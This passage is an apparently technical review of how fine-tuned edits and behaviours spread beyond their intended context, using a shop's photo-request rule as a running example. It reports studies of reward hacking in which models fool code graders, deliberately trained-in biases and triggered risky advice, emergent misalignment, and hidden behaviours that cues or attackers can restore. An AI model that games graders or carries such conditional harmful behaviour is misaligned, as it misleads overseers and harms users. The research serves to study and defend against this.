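The best-known test of inactivity uses negation. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editing methods on four datasets with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. In one example, the edit changes the model's completion of "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" from "French" to "English". The researchers then prompted the edited model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". In the reverse test, they edited the model with the statement that her mother language is not English and tested it with both prompts.

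The table shows how often Llama produced the edit's target word ("English" in the example) after editing with MEMIT. An answer counted only if every token matched.

| Edit | Test prompt | Is "English" right? | CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE | Wiki-Counterfact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "is English" | "is" | yes | 98.2% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| "is English" | "is not" | no | 69.4% | 87.0% | 60.0% | 6.2% |
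| "is not English" | "is not" | yes | 97.8% | 94.8% | 95.6% | 73.7% |
| "is not English" | "is" | no | 81.5% | 83.5% | 79.0% | 43.6% |

The last row is especially odd because the model stopped giving its old answer in most cases, even though someone whose mother language is not English can still be a French speaker. The other eight methods gave similar results, ranging in the second row from 67% to 77% on CounterFact and from 83% to 89% on ZsRE. Qwen showed the same pattern on these two datasets.

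Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but their figures don't support this for Wiki-Counterfact. On that dataset, the target appeared after "is not" in only 4% to 8% of cases with Llama and 2% to 15% with Qwen. The paper describes the error scores on this dataset as usually higher than elsewhere, but its tables show the opposite. Under a looser measure, which counts a failure whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one, Llama failed on 76% to 81% of the negated Wiki-Counterfact prompts. So the edits usually shifted Llama's probabilities in the wrong direction, even when it wrote something else.

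### The true-or-false test

In their second test, the edited model judges whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true. With MEMIT on CounterFact, Llama produced the new answer 98.2% of the time but judged only 64.6% of the statements true. For Qwen, the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%. On MQuAKE, they were 96.7% and 32.8% for Llama, and 69.9% and 14.9% for Qwen. In a few cases the score did not drop. With another method, EMMET, Qwen produced the new answer on MQuAKE 38.2% of the time but judged 74.1% of the statements true.

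The scoring makes the results look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers excluded statements that the model labeled true both before and after the edit, but counted statements that went from true to false as failures. Suppose the unedited model labels 20 of 100 statements true and 80 false, and the edit switches 5 of the 20 to false and 40 of the 80 to true. With the 15 statements that stayed true excluded, the score is 40 out of 85, or 47%, although the edit worked on half of the statements it needed to change. This bias is much too small to explain a fall from 93% to 37%.

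This only tests whether the edit generalizes to a new kind of question. The edit should make every statement in the set true, so a model that answered "true" to everything would score 100%. To test inactivity as well, the set would need statements that should stay false, such as that Darrieux's mother tongue is Spanish. For the shop, the set might include "Customers who report a damaged item should send a photo", which should be true, and "Customers who ask about delivery should send a photo", which should be false.

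### Is it a shortcut?

Liu and colleagues suggest that these edits link the subject directly to the new answer and largely ignore the words in between. They compare this to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an image makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Editing also searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, and its objective doesn't penalize that output when it is wrong.

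This is plausible because all nine methods are locate-then-edit methods like MEMIT, which act on the last token of the subject. Language models process text from left to right, so the vector at "Darrieux" can't depend on whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The edit makes the same change in either case, and only the model's later processing can account for the "not".

That later processing is poor even without an edit. Liu and colleagues report no results for unedited models on negated prompts, but Yoon and colleagues tested eight unedited models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest rate, 71%, which is about as bad as the edited Llama-3-8B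 on CounterFact. The questions and prompt formats differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but much of the failure in the second row of the table could come from the model rather than the edit. The models also repeated their original answers more often when they were more confident, and a successful edit makes a model very confident.

The last row of the table is harder to explain by weakness with negation, because its test prompt contains no negation. But that weakness could affect the editing step too. If a model barely distinguishes "is not" from "is", getting it to write "English" after either one may require almost the same internal change.

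Questions without negation provide better evidence for the shortcut. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, asked three MEMIT-edited models a different question about the edited subject. The models preferred the edit's answer to the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases. They did so in 18% to 21% of cases when asked the edited question about a different subject. These lower rates are still not negligible, although the paper describes them as virtually no overfitting.

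Ye and colleagues also explain why better optimisation can't fix this. As with context distillation on damage reports alone, the training loss can be equally low for a narrow edit and for one that makes the model say "English" whenever anyone mentions Darrieux. The model's answers to other questions then depend on its earlier training, on which weights the method changes and on details of the optimisation. Training on examples of those questions would remove this ambiguity. Ye and colleagues consider it impractical to gather such data for fact editing, where speed is the main attraction, but a shop with one rule can easily do so.

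The negation study covers a narrower set of methods than its title suggests. It leaves out retrieval systems, SERAC, WISE, networks that generate weight updates, and ordinary fine-tuning, including LoRA and preference training. We can therefore infer little from its results about a LoRA adapter trained on 300 policy questions along with the damage reports, but they are still a good reason to run the same four-way test on that adapter.

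None of the follow-ups is a direct rebuttal. The January 2026 paper on edit locality has the same lead author, but it is about the problem of reference answers rather than negation. Ye and colleagues partly defend older editing methods. They found that recent models, when used as ordinary chatbots, often combined an edited fact with other knowledge fluently, even after edits that did badly in the usual sentence-completion tests. Liu's negation prompts were also sentence completions, so a chatbot that reasons before it answers might handle them better.

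### Measuring a behaviour with its trigger removed

Researchers who study hidden behaviours face the same testing problem as the shop. They build "model organisms", which are models with a known behaviour trained into them, to test whether auditing tools can find it. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) measures each behaviour twice, once on questions that contain its trigger and once on questions with the trigger removed.

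The researchers used multiple-choice medical questions to train three biases into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, choosing a low dose for Asian patients, and diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women. For each bias, they used 1,500 synthetic questions with the trigger and 500 without it, for which the target was the original answer. They say the 500 helped make the behaviour conditional, but they give no comparison with training without them. In half of the questions with a trigger, the biased answer was also medically correct. If it had always been correct, the model could have learned to answer well without learning the bias. Without any such questions, the model would have lost too much of its medical skill.

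| Bias | Unedited model, trigger present / removed | Required after training | Trained models that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young patient, aggressive treatment | 29.6% / 22.8% | at least 60% / at most 30% | 43 of 279 |
| Asian patient, low dose | 25.6% / 24.4% | at least 60% / at most 30% | 61 of 162 |
| Woman, rheumatoid arthritis | 4.4% / 2.4% | at least 75% / at most 5% | 59 of 162 |

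Most of the trained models failed at least one requirement, even though the researchers had chosen the training settings with some care. The 30% limit is stricter than it looks because it covers every choice of aggressive treatment for older patients, not only false activations. The unedited model already chose aggressive treatment for 22.8% of these patients, sometimes because it was the right choice, so the limit allows a net rise of 7.2 points. More than 7.2% of the answers may have changed if some switched away from aggressive treatment.

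Each test set has only 50 questions, so a result of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The test therefore can't distinguish a model at its limit from an unedited one. A model that fails on 2 of the 50 arthritis questions passes with a 4% failure rate, but its true rate could be as high as 12%. The researchers also used these questions to choose among hundreds of trained models, which favours models that scored well by chance. A shop that trains 20 adapters and picks the best should test that one again on new messages.

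### Checking for damage

A broken model can have a low false activation rate. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the age bias with DPO but left out a term that keeps the chosen answer probable. The models chose aggressive treatment for only 15.0% of patients without the trigger, below the original 22.8%. But they also chose it for only 17.3% of young patients, and 43% of their replies contained no readable answer.

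The paper therefore adds several checks against the original model:

- Knowledge: accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and on 100 general medical questions.
- Chat quality: a judge's score on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary conversations.
- Reasoning style: whether a judge can tell which model wrote a solution to a school mathematics problem. If the judge is right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing, the model gets full marks. At 60% it scores 0.8.
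- Internal traces: whether the differences between the two models' internal activity on random web text reveal what the training was about.

The next table gives the average scores of the models that passed the behaviour test, as percentages of the best possible score. A score of 100% means a model did no worse than the original.

| Bias | Medical accuracy, supervised fine-tuning | Medical accuracy, DPO | Reasoning style, DPO | Reasoning style, DPO with chat data |
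| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 74.1% | 87.5% | 97.0% | 88.4% |
| Race | 89.1% | 98.8% | 95.3% | 88.7% |
| Gender | 79.1% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 93.5% |

DPO did much less damage to medical skill than supervised fine-tuning. Adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning did not eliminate the difference, so DPO's built-in tie to the original model probably doesn't fully explain it. In one model with the age bias, shrinking the trained adapter to 80% of its strength left both behaviour rates roughly unchanged, and medical accuracy improved as the adapter got weaker.

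Mixing in general chat data made the reasoning style less natural in all six comparisons. The chat data came from public collections of other models' replies, and the trained models picked up the formatting of those replies. With one collection, 11.1% of the solutions used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The shop can still follow the advice to include ordinary conversations in the training set, because it avoids this problem by training on its own assistant's replies.

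Anand gives the most extreme example of damage that the usual tests miss. After 1,000 edits with published settings, three of five combinations of model and editing method scored no better than chance on MMLU, while edit success stayed at 100% and locality looked normal. Even a good MMLU score doesn't rule out damage. A gently tuned LoRA adapter left the score unchanged at 62.75%, but the model's accuracy in answering from a set of contradictory documents fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. The shop should pick damage checks that resemble its assistant's work, such as reading an order record correctly or quoting the returns policy. It should run both these checks and the inactivity tests under every system prompt the assistant uses.

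### Looking beyond a fixed list of prompts

Every test so far depends on someone thinking of the right prompts. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes EVK-Bench, a search that needs no new text. A model converts each token of a prompt into a vector before processing it. EVK-Bench adds random noise to these vectors, either for the subject, for the relation (such as "mother language of") or for the whole prompt. It then feeds the same noisy input to the original and edited models and measures the cosine similarity of their final internal states. The benchmark has 6,000 such inputs, made from 2,000 CounterFact prompts.

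For GPT2-XL, an old and small model, the average similarity (where 1 means no change) was 0.68 after editing with AlphaEdit, 0.65 with MEMIT and 0.54 with ROME. AlphaEdit's side effect looks milder on the ordinary CounterFact locality test, where the score fell from 78.7% before editing to 70.1% after.

The two scales aren't comparable, though, and the noisy inputs have no clear correct behaviour. If the noise is slight, the input may still mean "the mother language of Danielle Darrieux", and the edit should apply. If the noise is strong, the input may not correspond to anything a person could type. A change in internal state also doesn't always change the reply, so a low similarity doesn't measure how often the edit activates falsely. Similarity could still help the shop compare two adapters that do equally well on written tests, if the shop has access to the model's internals.

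### How many tests a rare condition needs

The acceptable false activation rate depends on how rare the condition is. Suppose the shop receives 100,000 messages and 2% of them report damage. With a hit rate of 95%, the assistant correctly asks for a photo 1,900 times. If it also asks in reply to 1% of the other 98,000 messages, that adds 980 wrong requests, so only 66% of all its photo requests are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of messages that meet the condition, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false activation rate, then

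$$\text{share of activations that are right} = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}.$$

| Condition true in | False activation rate | Right activations | Wrong activations | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% of messages | 1% | 1,900 | 980 | 66% |
| 2% of messages | 0.1% | 1,900 | 98 | 95% |
| 0.2% of messages | 0.1% | 190 | 100 | 66% |

The formula also gives the highest acceptable false activation rate. If damage reports make up 2% of messages and the shop wants 90% of its photo requests to be right, that rate has to stay below about 0.22%.

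The rate in this formula is an average over the shop's real mail, so the shop should weight its test rates for near-scope and other messages by how often each group occurs in that mail. Suppose a tenth of the 98,000 messages are near-scope and trigger the rule 5% of the time, while the rest trigger it 0.1% of the time. The near-scope messages then cause 490 wrong requests and the others cause 88, for an overall rate of 0.59%.

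Showing that a rate is very low takes a lot of tests. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

so with no failures in $n$ tests, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$. Fifty clean tests show only that it is below 6%, and 300 show that it is below 1%. To claim less than 0.1%, the shop needs 3,000 clean tests. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%, and it would then take roughly 4,750 tests with no further failures to get back to 0.1%.

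The tests also have to be independent. If the assistant tends to fail on either all versions of a template or none, 3,000 messages made from 30 templates may give little more information than 30 independent tests. In the worst case, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Running the same message 100 times shows how much the assistant's replies to it vary, but doesn't test how it handles other messages. If an automatic judge wrongly flags 1% of good replies, it will report about 30 failures in 3,000 tests of an assistant that made no mistakes, so a person has to read every reply it flags.

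The result of even 3,000 independent tests applies only to messages like those tested. If they were all about crockery, the limit they set doesn't cover messages about the furniture the shop starts selling in spring. After launch, staff can read a random 100 of the assistant's photo requests each month and count how many were right. This gives a direct estimate of the share in the table above for the shop's actual mail. Because staff read only photo requests, they won't find damage reports the assistant missed, or replies to other customers that changed in some other way.

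## Finding out why an edit spreads, and confining it

When a behaviour turns up where it doesn't belong, the developer has to find the cause, because different causes need different fixes. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the evidence from one such case, which OpenAI traced through several generations of its models. The behaviour was a side effect of a reward, not a planned edit, but it spread beyond its training context as an edit can.

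### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which adds a system-prompt instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per reply under Nerdy as elsewhere, yet a third of all mentions came from conversations without that setting.

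The habit started in reinforcement learning, where a reward signal scores a model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI compared replies to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the replies that contained those words.

That signal applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so it did not explain the mentions in replies without that prompt. The company then tracked the words during training, with and without the prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 4% of replies with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.02% to 0.08% without it.

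The habit could also spread through later training data. Developers often use a model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many that contained goblins and gremlins, and also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Training on such replies strengthens the habit, so the next model writes more of them. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI describes no training run that left out only the reward or only the reused replies, so how much each contributed is unknown.

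OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added a conditional rule to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, to compensate for the fault in the model's weights. The rule, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces, bans talk of creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

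### Narrowness and the default persona

To study this kind of spread, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained four behaviours into Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, confirming a user's wrong answer, and reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They trained a separate model for each combination of base model, behaviour and one of 15 system prompts, 120 models in total.

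They measured how well each behaviour stayed in its training context by its narrowness,

$$\Delta = B(s_{\text{train}}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B(s_i),$$

where $B(s)$ is the rate of the behaviour under system prompt $s$, and $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the other prompts tested, excluding any that ask for the behaviour. One Qwen model, trained under "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under the others, so its narrowness was 16.6 points. A value near zero can mean that the behaviour spread everywhere or that the model never learned it, so a tester should report both rates as well.

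Their explanation is that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, and that this persona also influences its behavior in other roles. If the training prompt leaves the model close to this persona, training changes something all the roles share. If the prompt puts the model in a very different role, more of the change stays with that role.

Zhao and colleagues measured each system prompt's distance from the default before any fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model, both after the prompt and without one, and averaged the model's internal activity at the last token in each case. They then took the cosine distance between the two averages in the middle layers. Greater distance correlated with greater narrowness, at 0.72 on average for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for roughly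 half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama. Zhao and colleagues recommend using the distance only to rank training contexts, not to predict how far a behaviour will spread.

Narrowness can also be high when the spread is large enough for users to notice. Models trained on goblins under a few distinctive prompts mentioned them an average of 63.8% of the time under the training prompt and 0.4% elsewhere. If the training prompt covered only 2.5% of traffic, as Nerdy did, about a fifth of all goblin mentions would still occur elsewhere. One of the study's prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and goblins trained under it had a narrowness of 61.9 points, so ChatGPT's goblins may also have been fairly narrow by this measure.

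### Where the behaviour sits, and what makes it spread

To locate the learned behaviour, the team used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run into another. They gave the same input to a trained model and the original model it was trained from, then replaced the trained model's activity at one layer with the original's. They did this either at the system prompt or at the few fixed tokens that open every assistant reply.

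Patching the system prompt removed more of a behaviour when it was narrow, and patching the opening of the reply removed more when it was broad. For one broadly spreading model, patching the opening at a single layer cut reward hacking from 72% to 46%. This suggests that some behaviours spread because they depend on tokens found in every conversation. The comparison covered only goblins and reward hacking.

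The team also tried to make behaviours spread more by training a model first on one behaviour without a system prompt, then on another under a distinctive prompt. When the first behaviour was goblins and the second was confirming wrong answers, the narrowness of the second fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. The largest drops came from training the same behaviour twice, but these are less informative because the model had already learned to show it everywhere in the first stage. For a shop, a general update to the assistant's tone could therefore make a later rule spread farther.

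In a more direct test, they trained the model to respond to ordinary web text under the playful prompt as it would with no prompt. This reduced the prompt's distance from the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. The narrowness of reward hacking learned afterwards fell from 18.5 points to about zero, but that of goblins fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. A control aligned two unrelated prompts and barely changed the distance, yet the narrowness of confirming wrong answers still fell from 26.0 to 16.9. Spread seems to depend on distance from the default, but also on the behaviour and on extra training itself.

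### Persona-preserving regularisation

If spread happens through the default persona, holding that persona still should limit it. Persona-preserving regularisation (PPR) adds a KL penalty that applies only when there is no system prompt:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss under the training prompt, $f_0$ is the original model, and $f_\theta$ is the model in training. In the penalty, both models receive only the user's message $x$. C3PO's constraint on unrelated prompts has a similar purpose, but it varies the question instead of the system prompt. The table shows results after training under "You are a helpful assistant", a context in which behaviours spread easily.

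| Model and behaviour | Training prompt, plain | Other prompts, plain | Training prompt, PPR | Other prompts, PPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 24.5% |

The penalty applied in only one context, but the behaviour also fell sharply on average across the others. Llama still cheated in a quarter of its answers under other prompts, so the confinement was far from complete. A simpler version, which mixes the original model's replies without a system prompt into the training data, worked about as well.

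Zhao and colleagues also trained Llama to give risky financial advice after a trigger in the system prompt. Without PPR, narrowness was 8.2 points when the trigger was a number, 11.4 for a random code, 20.5 for a date and 39.3 for a strange persona. So using an unusual string alone did little to confine the behaviour. With PPR, narrowness was between 56.6 and 65.4 points for all four triggers.

The reinforcement-learning experiment used programming problems with a grader that the model could fool by defining the test function itself. One baseline, inoculation prompting, asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model links it to that request, then drops the request when the model is in use. The figures below are averages over four system prompts, which include the training prompt for every method except inoculation.

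| Method | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| With an ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| With inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 37.6% |
| With PPR | 44.2% | under 0.1% |

PPR's advantage over the ordinary KL penalty is therefore about 4 points of accuracy, which is uncertain because each method had only three runs, with standard deviations of 1 to 4 points. The drop in hacking is clear. But PPR kept hacking at 0.2% even under the training prompt, so this experiment shows that PPR prevented hacking, not that it confined hacking to that prompt. The team suggests that the penalty makes the model less likely to try the hack, so the reward has nothing to reinforce.

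All of these experiments used models with 4 or 8 billion weights and a fixed system prompt as the context. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds when the context comes from the conversation or a document. This matters for the shop because the condition for its rule is in the customer's message. PPR could keep the photo rule out of another product that uses the same model with a different prompt. It would do little to keep the rule out of answers to policy questions, because those questions reach the assistant under the same system prompt as damage reports.

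### Learning rates and layers

A developer might hope to confine an edit by training more gently. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this on five models with two behaviours, unsafe advice and flattery. They trained each behaviour on one subject, such as medicine, and measured it on others, such as home repairs. For each pair of subjects, the two rates followed roughly the same line across models and settings:

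$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate to a position on the bell curve, so 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Gentler training reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less of the behaviour.

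Unsafe advice spread less when the team trained only the last three layers than when it trained only the first three. The slope $\beta$ from medicine to home repairs was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. If the rate of unsafe advice rose from 50% to 84% in medicine, a rate that started at 16% in home repairs would rise to about 26% with the lower slope and 36% with the higher one. Flattery spread almost completely whichever layers the team trained, so a developer can't count on training only the last layers to confine every behaviour.

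The learning rate can matter more when the training data includes inactive examples, as it did in the fact-tag study. A developer should therefore compare settings at equal hit rates.

### When a behaviour only seems to have gone

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a behaviour has disappeared when it has only become conditional. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Such models often start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Developers have tried to prevent it by mixing in good data, training on good data afterwards, or changing the training prompts so the bad behaviour looks acceptable. The table compares ordinary test questions with ones that resemble the training data.

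| Training | Model | Harmful answers, ordinary questions | Harmful answers, with a cue | Cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipes, of which 20% are fish dishes with poison | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions | the sea or fish |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% | answer as a Python string |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% | answer as a Python string |
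| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% | answer as a Python string |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% | a teaching purpose |

The size of the effect varies widely. With GPT-4o, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered the cued rate only from 25.0% to 22.3%, so dilution did little to the conditional behaviour. Training on good chats afterwards worked much better, leaving a rate of 0.41%, or about ten harmful answers in 2,400. GPT-4o's rate in the teaching test was also only 0.3%.

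Inoculation prompting produced the least predictable cues. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The resulting models almost always called themselves Hitler when given that instruction. Without it, most rarely or never did, whereas models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in a substantial share of replies, much as edited facts persisted despite the word "not" in the negation tests. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a similar failure with negated prompts, though its strength varied widely between training runs.

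Training on a model's own replies helped in some cases. With another dataset, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers under the inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after training on its own replies, and 21.6% after training on another model's. All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about the size of the effect after reinforcement learning.

Hiding a behaviour more thoroughly doesn't remove it either. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) used an invented token as the training prompt and deleted it before deployment so that users couldn't type it. In the tests that could detect a difference, typing an ordinary English inoculation prompt brought back harmful answers 12% to 32% of the time in models trained with that prompt, and at most 8% of the time in models trained with the token. Attackers with access to the weights could still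 find text that partly restored the behaviour in two of the three models.

### Choosing test contexts

A shop that retires the photo rule by training on ordinary conversations should therefore test the assistant on messages with the same system prompt, greetings and layout as the old training examples. Even if the behaviour doesn't appear on generic questions, it may still appear on messages like these. Tests of whether a rule still in use stays inactive when it should also need such messages, with the condition made false.

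If there are too many possible contexts to test, the model's internal activity can help in choosing which ones to test. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared the activity under each candidate system prompt with the average activity on the training examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, similarity in activity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of harmful answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts. For a second behaviour, writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. Text similarity probably failed there because prompts that forbid capitals are worded much like the one that asks for them.

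These correlations somewhat overstate the relationship, because the team chose the layer where it was strongest. They still support ranking a few hundred contexts by internal similarity and testing the closest first, which is quick for anyone with access to the weights. Testing a random sample of the rest helps catch cues that the ranking misses.

### Surface cues and missing near misses

Large training sets contain many accidental cues. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to developers assembling data in separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. If all the coding requests happen to use formal language, the model may treat formal language as a request for code. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Some feature of the question had apparently triggered the habit of contradicting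 the user.

Their tool SURF searches for such cues automatically. It describes prompts by features, such as "the query is in Russian", has a model write prompts that combine up to five features, and scores the replies for the unwanted behaviour. Features from high-scoring prompts then appear more often in the next round. A second tool, TURF, looks for the cause in the training data. The shop could run a similar search for unnecessary photo requests, using features such as product, tone and length.

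Once the cue is known, the usual remedy is to add examples that contain the cue but not the behaviour. Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, measured how much this helps against conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice, and added a set of ordinary requests with good answers, equal in size to 20% of the bad-advice data. In some versions, half of the added examples were copies of the other half with a sentence about the user's situation attached. The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers to general questions that came with a sentence about the training subject.

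| Added examples | Security | Legal | Medical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary requests | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half of them copies, unchanged | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Copies with an everyday sentence | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Copies with a sentence from the fine-tuning data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The amount of added data was the same in every row, so the improvement came from the attached sentences. On the training subject, the models still gave the learned bad advice in 93% to 99% of answers, so the added examples barely lowered the hit rate. The test used only one small model, but unlike the earlier measurements of near misses, it covers a text assistant's ordinary conversation.

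The shop could take opening sentences from its damage reports, such as "I bought the teapot for my mother's birthday", and put them before questions about delivery. It would have to leave out any sentence that reports the damage, since that would make the condition true.

Errors in these examples can cause the behaviour to spread. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used a small set of clean examples, shown under varied system prompts, to keep an unwanted behaviour from leaking into other contexts. Leakage rose substantially when some of these examples contained the behaviour by mistake. The reverse error, clean answers among the examples meant to show the behaviour, had little effect on leakage but weakened the behaviour where the prompt asked for it. The shop's near misses are therefore especially worth checking for stray photo requests.

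### An order for diagnosis

If the photo rule spreads, the shop can check four possible causes, starting with the cheapest test:

1. Surface cue. Take messages that wrongly triggered a photo request and change one feature at a time, such as the word "damaged", the product or the tone. If the request disappears after a change that leaves the meaning intact, the assistant is relying on that feature.
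2. Missing near misses. Search the training set for messages that have the feature but don't meet the condition. If there are few or none, or if some of their replies ask for a photo, correct the data and train again from the original model.
3. Shared default behaviour. Run the same messages without the system prompt and under several unrelated ones. If photo requests are about as common there, the edit has probably changed the assistant's default behaviour. Add the original model's replies in those contexts to the training data, or use PPR.
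4. Reused outputs. If the habit survives these corrections, or appears in a new model that never trained on the rule, search the later training data for replies written by the edited assistant. Remove the unwarranted photo requests before the next training run, because a model already in training may pick up the habit from them, as GPT-5.5 did.
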